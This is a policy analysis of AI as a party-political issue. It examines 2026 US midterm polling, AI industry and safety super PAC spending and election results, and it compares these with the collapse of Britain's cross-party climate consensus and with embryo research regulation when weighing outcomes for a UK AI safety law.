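Both sides of this debate may underestimate the importance of timing. The next general election need not take place until August 2029, and public concern can change much faster than that. After an AI incident in 2026, ministers would have nearly three years to pass a law, sign a treaty or wait for people to lose interest. If a similar incident happened a month before polling day, party leaders would have to take a position within days, before they could find out what their own supporters wanted.

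## What happened when AI became an election issue in the United States?

In the 2026 midterm elections, many Democrats campaigned against data centres and the technology industry, and their party won control of Congress. Anger about AI probably helped them, but more voters cared about the economy than about AI, and nobody has yet separated the effect of AI from the effect of an unpopular president. Democrats had become more worried about AI than Republicans, but this change began well before the autumn campaign.

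Midterms take place halfway through a president's four-year term. At them, Americans elect the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. The 2026 midterms were on 3 November.

### Voters in the spring

Early in the year, majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March and found that 65% held this view, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

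In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI rules should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation. Voters chose protecting the public by 80% to 19%, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in favour.

The parties were 24 points apart in the Annenberg survey and only six in the Fox News poll, probably because the questions differed. Fox News asked what rules should aim for, whereas Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, so a Republican who answered "too little" was criticising a Republican president. Even in the Fox News poll, the parties disagreed about foreign policy. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

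Voters also judged politicians by party. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was smaller than the 75- or 76-point gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was very large for an issue on which both sides wanted much the same thing.

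### What the politicians did

Trump opposed any slowdown, mainly because he feared that China would overtake the United States. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and dismissed the need for guardrails. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would, in Trump's words, "self-police". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

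Many of Trump's supporters wanted stronger regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia between 7 and 15 October. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans, thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves.

Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but had no common policy, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres. Other candidates focused on electricity bills, tax breaks for developers or the political influence of billionaires.

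Data centres were easier to campaign on than superintelligence because voters could see them and companies wanted to build them in particular towns. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders. Among supporters of Republican candidates, the figures were 44% and 14%.

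Several Republicans therefore moved away from Trump's position. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and a candidate for the Senate, also changed his position. In Florida, the Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI regulation.

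### Did the gap between the parties grow?

An autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC seems to show a wide gap between Democrats and Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans. In July, YouGov had asked a similar question and found a smaller gap, with 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly.

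These polls used different samples and wording, so they do not show that the gap doubled in three months. Asking the same question in the same words each time measures change more reliably.

The longest such series is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The table shows the share of each party's supporters who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

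| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried, by half the earlier margin. The parties also switched places on jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did.

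Trump's remarks in September cannot explain this, because Pew ran its latest survey in June. The parties changed places between 2024 and 2025, around the time he returned to office. People may have followed their leaders, or they may worry less about a powerful technology when their own party is in government. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar change in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations. Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had become much worse.

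Most of the change in concern about AI in Pew's surveys came from people with strong political views. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among moderates in either party.

The parties also differ more about how serious the risks are than about whether they exist. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026), 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. But according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans thought the risks were very serious. The Wisconsin figures combine people who are mildly worried with people who are deeply worried, so they would not show such a gap.

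Republicans who worry about AI may still oppose slowing it down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

Neither party had a clear lead on AI. Rothschild reports a New York Times/Siena poll from September in which 42% of voters trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40% the Democrats, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. In the Associated Press poll, whose figures Scripps News published, about four in ten people chose "neither" when they had that option, and nearly two in ten trusted both parties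 equally. A poll that pushes such people to name a party mostly records weak preferences, which may explain why the results were so unstable.

### The money

American law lets political action committees called super PACs raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

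| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules for AI | Stricter regulation |
| Main funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Both networks had raised more than they spent. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) puts Leading the Future's funds at $125 million and those of Public First's main committee at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future had separate branches for Democrats and Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the network also had a non-profit arm that could run advertisements about AI without naming its donors.

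Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, and Public First's won 59% of the time. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the difference does not show that it spent its money better.

Most of the money went into primaries, the elections in which voters choose a party's candidate. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept analysed official records and found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Turnout is usually lower in a primary and the candidates are often little known, so advertising can make more difference. In a safe seat, the primary also effectively decides who goes to Congress.

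The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost the primary in June. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much, so his defeat is weak evidence that the industry can buy the result it wants.

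It may even have hurt the industry. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not give again.

Spending on candidates did not guarantee their loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Donalds before he backed the kind of state rules its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after the election.

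A third group, Guardrails Alliance, was founded in June to counter the industry's committees and copied their tactic of punishing opponents. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### The results

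Democrats won several races in which they had attacked data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after calling his halt on permits a pause "in name only" and promising a proper moratorium. Paxton lost the Senate race to another Democrat, James Talarico. Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship of Georgia, ending more than 20 years of Republican control.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted, whom he had criticised for voting for tax breaks for data centre developers. Before the election, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

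The greatest surprise was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, whose technology plans included better protection for children online. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to the industry put $4.8 million into Graham's campaign.

Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a state AI law, will also enter Congress. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign, and Wiener won with help from Public First.

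Voters also decided directly on data centres in dozens of towns and counties. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that they supported restrictions in all but one of 41 local ballots across ten states. The measures ranged from advisory votes to outright bans, and more than half were in Ohio. (Other trackers used different counts.)

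### Did AI move votes?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%).

But voters can call many things major factors. Before the election, Pew asked registered voters about 16 issues one at a time, and 44% said AI was very important to their vote. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter considered about eight of them very important. AI came 11th, far behind the economy at 84%. It mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than to supporters of Republican candidates (34%), so many of those who cared most about AI were probably going to vote Democratic anyway.

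WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. The question left out everything else about the candidate, and a Republican who prefers guardrails may still never consider voting for a Democrat.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Local ballot measures let them oppose data centres without abandoning their party, which helps to explain why those measures did so much better than Democratic candidates.

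The most direct attempt to link AI to votes is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed data centres in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

Much of that lead would exist even if data centres had changed nobody's vote, because 76% of Democrats in the survey opposed them, compared with 52% of Republicans. At those rates, a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans would include 128 opponents, 59% of them Democrats. The researchers still found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, but their article doesn't give its size. The survey also can't show which came first, since people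 who had already decided to vote Democratic may have turned against data centres after hearing their candidates attack them.

The economy and Trump are simpler explanations for the result than AI. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, and described the election as a referendum on the president. An investment analyst quoted by Free Press Journal thought it looked more like a referendum on AI. The exit polls support CBS's interpretation, although AI could have decided close races such as Brown's.

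The results are also weak evidence of how voters would respond to a campaign on loss of control, because people can oppose a data centre over noise without having any opinion about superintelligence. When people explained their views on data centres in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

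### How Congress voted

The clearest votes in Congress on AI took place more than a year before the midterms. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Neither vote is a good measure of what members thought about AI. A Republican who disliked the ban had to accept it or reject Trump's entire economic programme. In the Senate, even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after an attempted compromise collapsed. House Republicans proposed another, temporary ban two months later.

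Voters seem to dislike bans on state AI regulation. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes such bans. In the poll, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted for a ban, and 15% said they would be more likely to.

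But voters do not necessarily want each state to write its own rules. In the Annenberg survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead. Many people might accept a strict national law that replaced state laws, but they would have more reason to object to one that cancelled state laws and put nothing in their place.

Voters and Congress are further apart on creating new rules. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland study, found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. About four in five supporters of each party also wanted AI systems that make important decisions, for example about health insurance or hiring, to pass a government test before they are used. These proposals came from bills already in Congress.

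Bills to regulate AI can fail even when most voters in both parties support them. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, and the president can veto whatever passes. Leading the Future therefore needs only enough allies to block a bill at one of these stages, so its spending on safe seats may help it more than its record in close races suggests.

### What carries over to Britain?

A British AI company could not easily copy Leading the Future's strategy, because Britain has no public primaries to spend money on. Party members and officials choose candidates for Parliament. Someone who wanted to remove an MP over AI would have to persuade the local party, or wait for a general election, in which most people vote for a party rather than a person.

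British law also limits election spending. In the 2024 general election, the limit was about £34 million for the national campaign of a party standing in every seat in Great Britain, and less than £1 million for an outside group. The two American AI networks together spent more than twice the party limit. Broadcasters in Britain cannot sell political advertising. But legal donors could give a party any amount, so AI companies or their investors could still try to gain influence by funding one.

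They would probably approach party leaders, who matter more in Britain than in the United States. Abbott and Donalds could adjust to local opinion without Trump's permission, whereas an MP who defies the whips risks suspension from the parliamentary party. British parties are therefore less likely to divide in public, but a leader who changes position can bring most of the party's MPs along. A prime minister with a majority also does not need 60% of the votes in a second chamber to pass a law.

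Americans who were angry with Trump about data centres had one realistic alternative, the Democrats, who gained most from that anger. British voters who turn against the government over AI can choose between several other parties, so even a popular campaign against AI companies might just split the protest vote.

Britain also has a much smaller AI industry to fight over. American companies and their investors funded both sides of the midterm campaign, while Google DeepMind, the most prominent AI laboratory in London, belongs to an American company. Trump's argument about staying ahead of China is also harder to make in a country that is not in the lead.

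The dispute over data centres could spread to Britain more easily, because local objections are much the same in both countries. British residents cannot force a binding local ballot, as voters in Ohio did, so they would have to press councillors and MPs. If the American pattern held, Labour and Conservative voters would both object to a data centre near their homes, but most would still vote for their usual party.

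## What would follow if the cross-party consensus broke?

If the main British parties started to disagree about AI safety, many of their supporters would probably keep worrying about AI but become less sure that they wanted a law. Something similar happened with climate change after the Conservatives turned against the national target for cutting emissions. The Climate Change Act has survived so far, partly because only Parliament can repeal it. Britain has no equivalent law on AI, so a new government could abandon most of its predecessor's AI policy without asking Parliament.

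### How the climate consensus began and ended

In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and only five Conservatives voted against it, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). The Act set an emissions target for 2050 and required governments to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, 12 years in advance. It also created the Climate Change Committee, whose experts advise ministers but cannot overrule them.

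The consensus on climate grew out of competition between the parties. Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth drafted a climate bill in 2005, and MPs from the three main parties introduced it in the Commons. Tony Blair's Labour government considered it unnecessary. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December and wanted to improve his party's image, backed the campaign and published his own bill in September 2006. A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, remembers him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the idea. In November the government promised a bill.

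In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised Britain's target from an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions to net zero, which means Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits. All three major parties kept this target in their 2024 manifestos (Self, 2024, *New parliament considerably ‘greener’ than its predecessor, MP survey suggests*).

Kemi Badenoch became Conservative leader that November and soon called the target "impossible". On 2 October 2025 her party promised to repeal the whole Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argued that the Act was making people poorer while global emissions kept rising. Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash* quoted May as saying the pledge "upends 17 years of consensus". Reform UK had already promised to abandon net zero.

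### Did leaders or voters change first?

Conservative MPs changed their position on net zero faster than Conservative voters did. Climate Barometer, a research group, commissions YouGov polls of MPs and the public on climate policy. In October 2024, 81% of Conservative MPs supported net zero by 2050. By April 2025, after Badenoch had rejected the target, only 40% did, according to Johnstone's *Confusion among MPs over net zero*. Around that time, 54% of Conservative voters still supported the target and 38% opposed it.

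There was no general election between the two polls of MPs, so new members cannot explain the 41-point fall among Conservatives. The fall is also larger than the margin of error, which is roughly 25 points because each poll probably included only about 20 Conservatives. Some MPs may have changed what they told pollsters without changing their views.

Persuasion UK's *Opposition and apathy* (2026), a review of eight rounds of Climate Barometer's polls and other data, concludes that politicians and the media divided before support among right-leaning voters softened. More in Common's *Climate Action Week webinar* (2025) reports that support for the target among Conservative voters fell from 65% to 41% between April 2024 and June 2025. The gap between them and Labour voters tripled, from eight points to 24.

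But many voters had become less keen on climate policy before Badenoch became leader. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) reports that support for subsidising electric cars, even if fuel duty might rise, fell from 51% in 2021 to 39% in April 2024. Since 2021, the public had also become less concerned about climate change relative to other issues. Party leaders therefore turned existing doubts about cost into opposition to the target, and many of their supporters followed.

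*Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support* (Fisher, 2026) shows how far opinion on the net zero law moved. Deltapoll has asked the same question about it since 2019.

| Year | Approve | Neither or don't know | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 2021 | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| 2023 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| 2024 | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| 2025 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| 2026 | 46% | 36% | 19% |

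(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Since 2019, disapproval of net zero has risen by 11 points and the share with no clear view by four. The largest rise in disapproval came between June 2024 and March 2025, when Badenoch became leader. Fisher emphasises that Britain has become more ambivalent about net zero rather than more hostile to it, but that is true only of the past year, when disapproval rose by just one point.

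IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees that support has fallen much. *Revealed* (2026), its report, puts support at a consistent 60% or so, and suggests that where attitudes seem to have shifted, people have mostly changed party rather than changed their minds. That could explain a wider gap between the parties, but not the 14-point fall in Deltapoll's national total, which isn't affected by voters switching party. Wording may explain some of the disagreement, because Deltapoll asks about a law that binds the government, and a person can support the goal without wanting the law.

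The share of people who thought humans were the main cause of climate change hardly changed, from 61% in 2019 to 60% in 2026. But among people who held this belief, approval of the law fell from about 77% (47 out of 61) to 58% (35 out of 60). A party could likewise turn its supporters against an AI law without convincing any of them that AI is safe.

### What survived the break

The Act still works much as before. On 24 June 2026, MPs approved the next carbon budget by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The budget commits Britain to cutting emissions by 87% by 2040, the level the Climate Change Committee had advised. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it (Holder, *A decisive moment*). A day earlier, the Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to express regret about its effect on energy prices and industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order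 2026*, 2026), but this did not stop the budget.

To repeal the Act, a government would need to get a bill through both Houses. Estelle Dehon, a barrister, told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar new commitments would breach several treaties. While the Act stands, courts can enforce it against ministers of any party. The High Court twice ruled that the last Conservative government's plans for meeting a carbon budget were unlawful.

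The effect on investment is harder to judge. Murray's *A terrible decision for business* reports warnings from business groups that the pledge to repeal the Act would undermine investment. In June 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said in *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* that companies had announced more than £90 billion of private investment in clean energy since July 2024. That total counts announcements, not spending, and includes some made before the Conservatives' pledge. Investment evidently did not stop, but nobody knows how much more there would have been if the parties had still agreed.

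### Embryo research, where agreement held

The history of British embryo research shows that politicians can disagree strongly about a technology without turning it into a contest between parties. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Her committee's 1984 report recommended that a body with legal powers license research on human embryos, and that nobody keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed any research on human embryos.

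MPs did not accept the compromise immediately. In February 1985 they voted by 238 to 66 for a Private Member's Bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing authority. In April 1990, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research for up to 14 days, and that year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created a regulator with legal powers.

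The parties gave their MPs a free vote, so supporters and opponents sat on both sides of the Commons. Voters therefore had no party line to follow. Parliament updated the rules under Labour in 2008 and under a Conservative-led coalition in 2015, but kept the 14-day limit both times.

The voluntary authority resembled AISI, and it lasted about six years before the legal regulator replaced it. But the comparison has limits. Embryo research had a clear 14-day limit, while experts have no single measure of when an AI system becomes dangerous. Embryo researchers also worked in British laboratories that inspectors could visit. And a free vote is easier to offer on a question of conscience than on a technology that ministers regard as vital to growth and relations with Washington.

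### Where AI differs from climate change

A new prime minister could change AI policy much more easily than climate policy. Ministers created and renamed AISI without an Act of Parliament, and could close it the same way. Courts also have no legal target on AI to enforce.

AI also changes faster. Seventeen years passed between the Climate Change Act and the pledge to repeal it, and carbon budgets are set more than a decade ahead. AI companies release more capable models every few months. If one government spent two years passing a law and the next suspended it for a whole parliament, companies could release several generations of models without any legal check.

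An AI safety law would also have fewer businesses in Britain to defend it than climate policy has. Beament, in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*, cites a report by the consultancy arm of the Confederation of British Industry, which found that the net zero economy supports 1.1 million British workers. Those workers and their employers have a reason to defend climate policy. An AI safety law would mainly affect a few large companies, most of them American.

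This makes an AI law safer in one respect. Persuasion UK found that support for climate policies weakens when people associate them with cost, hassle or unfairness, as with heat pumps and the end of petrol cars. A law that makes developers test their models would not require households to replace their boilers or cars. Voters might still turn against it if companies responded by keeping popular products out of Britain.

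The argument that Britain cannot make a difference alone applies to AI laws as well as net zero. Persuasion UK found that the attacks on net zero that were hardest to answer were claims that it is unrealistic, or pointless because of other countries' emissions. It attributed their strength to public weariness rather than deep ideological opposition. A party that opposed an AI law could easily argue that China will build dangerous systems whatever Britain does.

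### How party conflict could damage AI policy

One fear is that voters would adopt opposite views on AI because their leaders had. This partly happened with climate policy, where the gap between Conservative and Labour voters tripled in about a year. But many supporters did not fully adopt their leaders' views. In August 2026, 39% of Conservative supporters still approved of the net zero law, more than disapproved of it. Even among Reform UK supporters, only 35% disapproved. AI would start from a similar position to climate change before that consensus broke, because Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between support for regulating AI and either political ideology or trust in government.

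Each new government might also undo the last one's laws. Nobody can yet say whether this will happen to the Climate Change Act, because the Conservatives have not returned to power. In Australia, a Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and the conservative coalition that replaced it abolished the policy two years later. The prospect of repeal can also weaken a law, because an AI company that expected a friendlier government in two years would have less reason to build expensive testing into its work.

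Party conflict could also harm the expert bodies that politicians rely on. Badenoch said that the Climate Change Committee "wants us to eat insects", a claim that Carbon Brief found to be untrue. The Labour government still accepted the committee's advice on the 2026 carbon budget. AISI is more vulnerable because it needs companies to show it their models voluntarily. Companies would have less reason to do so if they expected the next government to close it.

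AISI's ties to both large parties may protect it less than they seem to. A Conservative prime minister founded it and Labour kept it, but the Conservatives also helped to bring about the Climate Change Act, which Badenoch still called "Labour's law".

The last danger is that other governments would trust Burnham's offers on AI less if the opposition had promised to withdraw them. A binding treaty would reduce this problem. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union, for example, commits both sides to the aim of climate neutrality by 2050 and limits how far they can weaken climate protection. A voluntary statement by the G20 would not bind a future prime minister.

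A domestic law can also give a country influence abroad. New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly based climate laws on the British Act, and 69 countries now have similar laws, up from four when it passed. Britain would find it harder to offer its AI law as a model if half of Parliament wanted to repeal it.

### How it could help

The history of the Climate Change Act is also the best evidence that competition between parties makes ministers act. The Blair government resisted a climate law until Cameron demanded one. But Cameron wanted to do more than Labour, whereas Badenoch wants to do less, and her challenge has coincided with doubts inside the government. More in Common's *Local and Devolved Elections Climate Report* (2026) describes regular briefings from within Labour about whether the target is affordable and effective.

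For AI, the direction in which parties competed would therefore matter more than how hard they competed. Labour might introduce a law to avoid looking complacent if the Liberal Democrats and another party tried to outdo each other on safety, but it might decide that a law was too risky if a large party campaigned against regulation. Ministers can also legislate on a difficult technology without any pressure from party competition, as they did on embryo research, although that took them six years from Warnock's report.

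The claim that conflict between parties makes an issue more important to voters has less support. About a third of voters named climate change among their top three issues in 2023, when the parties still broadly agreed on the net zero target. By May 2026 only about one in seven did. The cost of living probably pushed it down, and it might have fallen further without the argument between the parties. But public concern about the environment peaked during the 2021 Glasgow summit, when both large parties supported net zero.

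Conflict seems to have improved scrutiny of carbon budgets. Cooper (2026) reports in *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* that Parliament hardly discussed the previous budget, but that in 2026 ministers agreed to a half-day debate on the floor of the Commons. Senior Conservatives had been calling for fuller debates since 2023. An AI law would benefit from similar scrutiny of its costs and effectiveness.

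The most principled argument for conflict is that voters deserve a choice. Green Alliance's *Sustaining the political mandate for climate action* (2023), based on interviews with MPs, reported that politicians had been reluctant to discuss the challenges of net zero with the public. About a quarter of voters oppose the target, and for years no large party represented them. King's College London found that 44% of people would be more likely to vote for a party committed to strong climate action even at a higher cost, while 32% would prefer one that slowed climate action, and both groups now have parties to choose from.

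Most voters who have no large party representing their views on AI want stricter action, such as a pause, and few want less regulation. A large party that promised a pause would therefore represent many more of them than one that promised to deregulate.

But people vote for a whole party rather than a single policy. In More in Common's 2025 research, only 12% of Reform UK supporters said its net zero policies drew them to the party, compared with four in five for immigration. IPPR found that 4% of voters who had switched from Labour to Reform UK gave climate or net zero as a reason. If Reform UK won an election and abolished the net zero target, it would be keeping a promise that had attracted few of its voters, and the same could easily happen with a promise about AI.

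The climate evidence suggests that party competition is most useful before a law exists and most harmful afterwards, since it helped to create the Climate Change Act and now threatens it. Britain has no AI law, so it has less to lose from party competition than it would if it already had a good one, provided that at least one large party competes to do more about AI's risks.

### If MPs and voters stop agreeing

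MPs could also lose touch with voters while the parties still agreed with each other. If voters became much more worried about AI than MPs, people who wanted action would look outside the large parties. Some might support a challenger party, and others might protest. A contributor to LabourList noted in spring 2026 that campaigns such as PauseAI and QuitGPT had formed, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been the target of two attacks in a month. The contributor expected public pressure mainly to make politicians react to short-term shifts in opinion.

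MPs could fall behind public opinion without realising it. IPPR found that Conservative MPs underestimated public support for net zero by about 18 points. At least 57% of Labour MPs underestimated it too, according to LabourList's *The public support net zero; Labour should too* (2026). One possible reason is that online news was more than two and a half times as negative about net zero as the public was. A noisy argument about AI could similarly lead MPs to think voters are more divided than they are.

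A serious incident would then force MPs to catch up quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where major events have strongly affected what people want from regulation. Laws written under such pressure are often poor. After a series of dog attacks in 1991, Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act within about two months. It banned certain types of dog, and critics have complained ever since that it targets dogs for their appearance rather than their behaviour. In 1997 Parliament amended it so that courts no longer had to order the destruction of every banned dog whose owner broke the law.

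Ministers can reduce this risk by preparing a bill before they need it. Friends of the Earth's draft was more than a year old when the Blair government gave way, and civil servants and MPs then spent two more years improving the idea. After an incident, an AI bill that committees had already examined would be a much better starting point than one written in a fortnight.

The opposite danger is that MPs would go further than voters would accept. Climate policy shows how this happens. A majority of voters supported the target, but support for a tax on foods that damage the environment fell from 46% in 2021 to 32% in 2025, and opponents of electric car subsidies came to outnumber supporters. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* reports a warning from the Environmental Audit Committee, a group of MPs, that politicians cannot assume public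 consent when costs come early and unevenly and benefits come later or are hard to see.

This warning applies even more strongly to AI safety, because the main benefit of a good law would be to prevent a disaster. Voters would notice if a company withdrew a popular service from Britain, but they would not see the attack or accident that a test had prevented. Most people want stricter rules than the government has proposed, but MPs could still go further than voters want by passing a ban broad enough to stop products that people already use.

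### Four possible outcomes

If the parties keep agreeing with each other and with voters, Britain could pass a modest law on testing the most powerful models, and it would probably survive a change of government, as the law on embryo research did. But ministers might delay it, because waiting does them no political harm when every party says much the same thing and few people choose how to vote based on the issue.

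If the parties agree with each other but not with voters, the result depends on whether MPs or voters are more worried about AI. If voters are more worried, MPs would probably leave Britain without an AI law until an incident, then pass one quickly with support from all sides. If MPs are more worried, they could easily pass a strict law, but a challenger party could campaign against it once voters noticed the costs.

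If the parties split on AI and their voters followed them, the law would depend on who won the election. A government with a majority could pass strong rules within months, and its successor could repeal them. One Parliament cannot bind the next, but reversal would be slower and more public if an Act placed duties on AI companies, a regulator had its own legal powers and the government had signed a treaty. By contrast, a minister could end a policy that relies on voluntary testing simply by making an announcement.

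If both kinds of agreement failed, parties would fight over AI while their leaders ignored their own supporters. Climate policy has moved some way in this direction, since the Conservatives promise to repeal a law that more of their supporters favour than oppose. On AI, one party might promise a ban that its voters found too costly, while another promised to deregulate against its voters' wishes. Whichever party won would probably do so because of immigration or the cost of living, so Britain would get an AI policy that hardly anyone had voted for.
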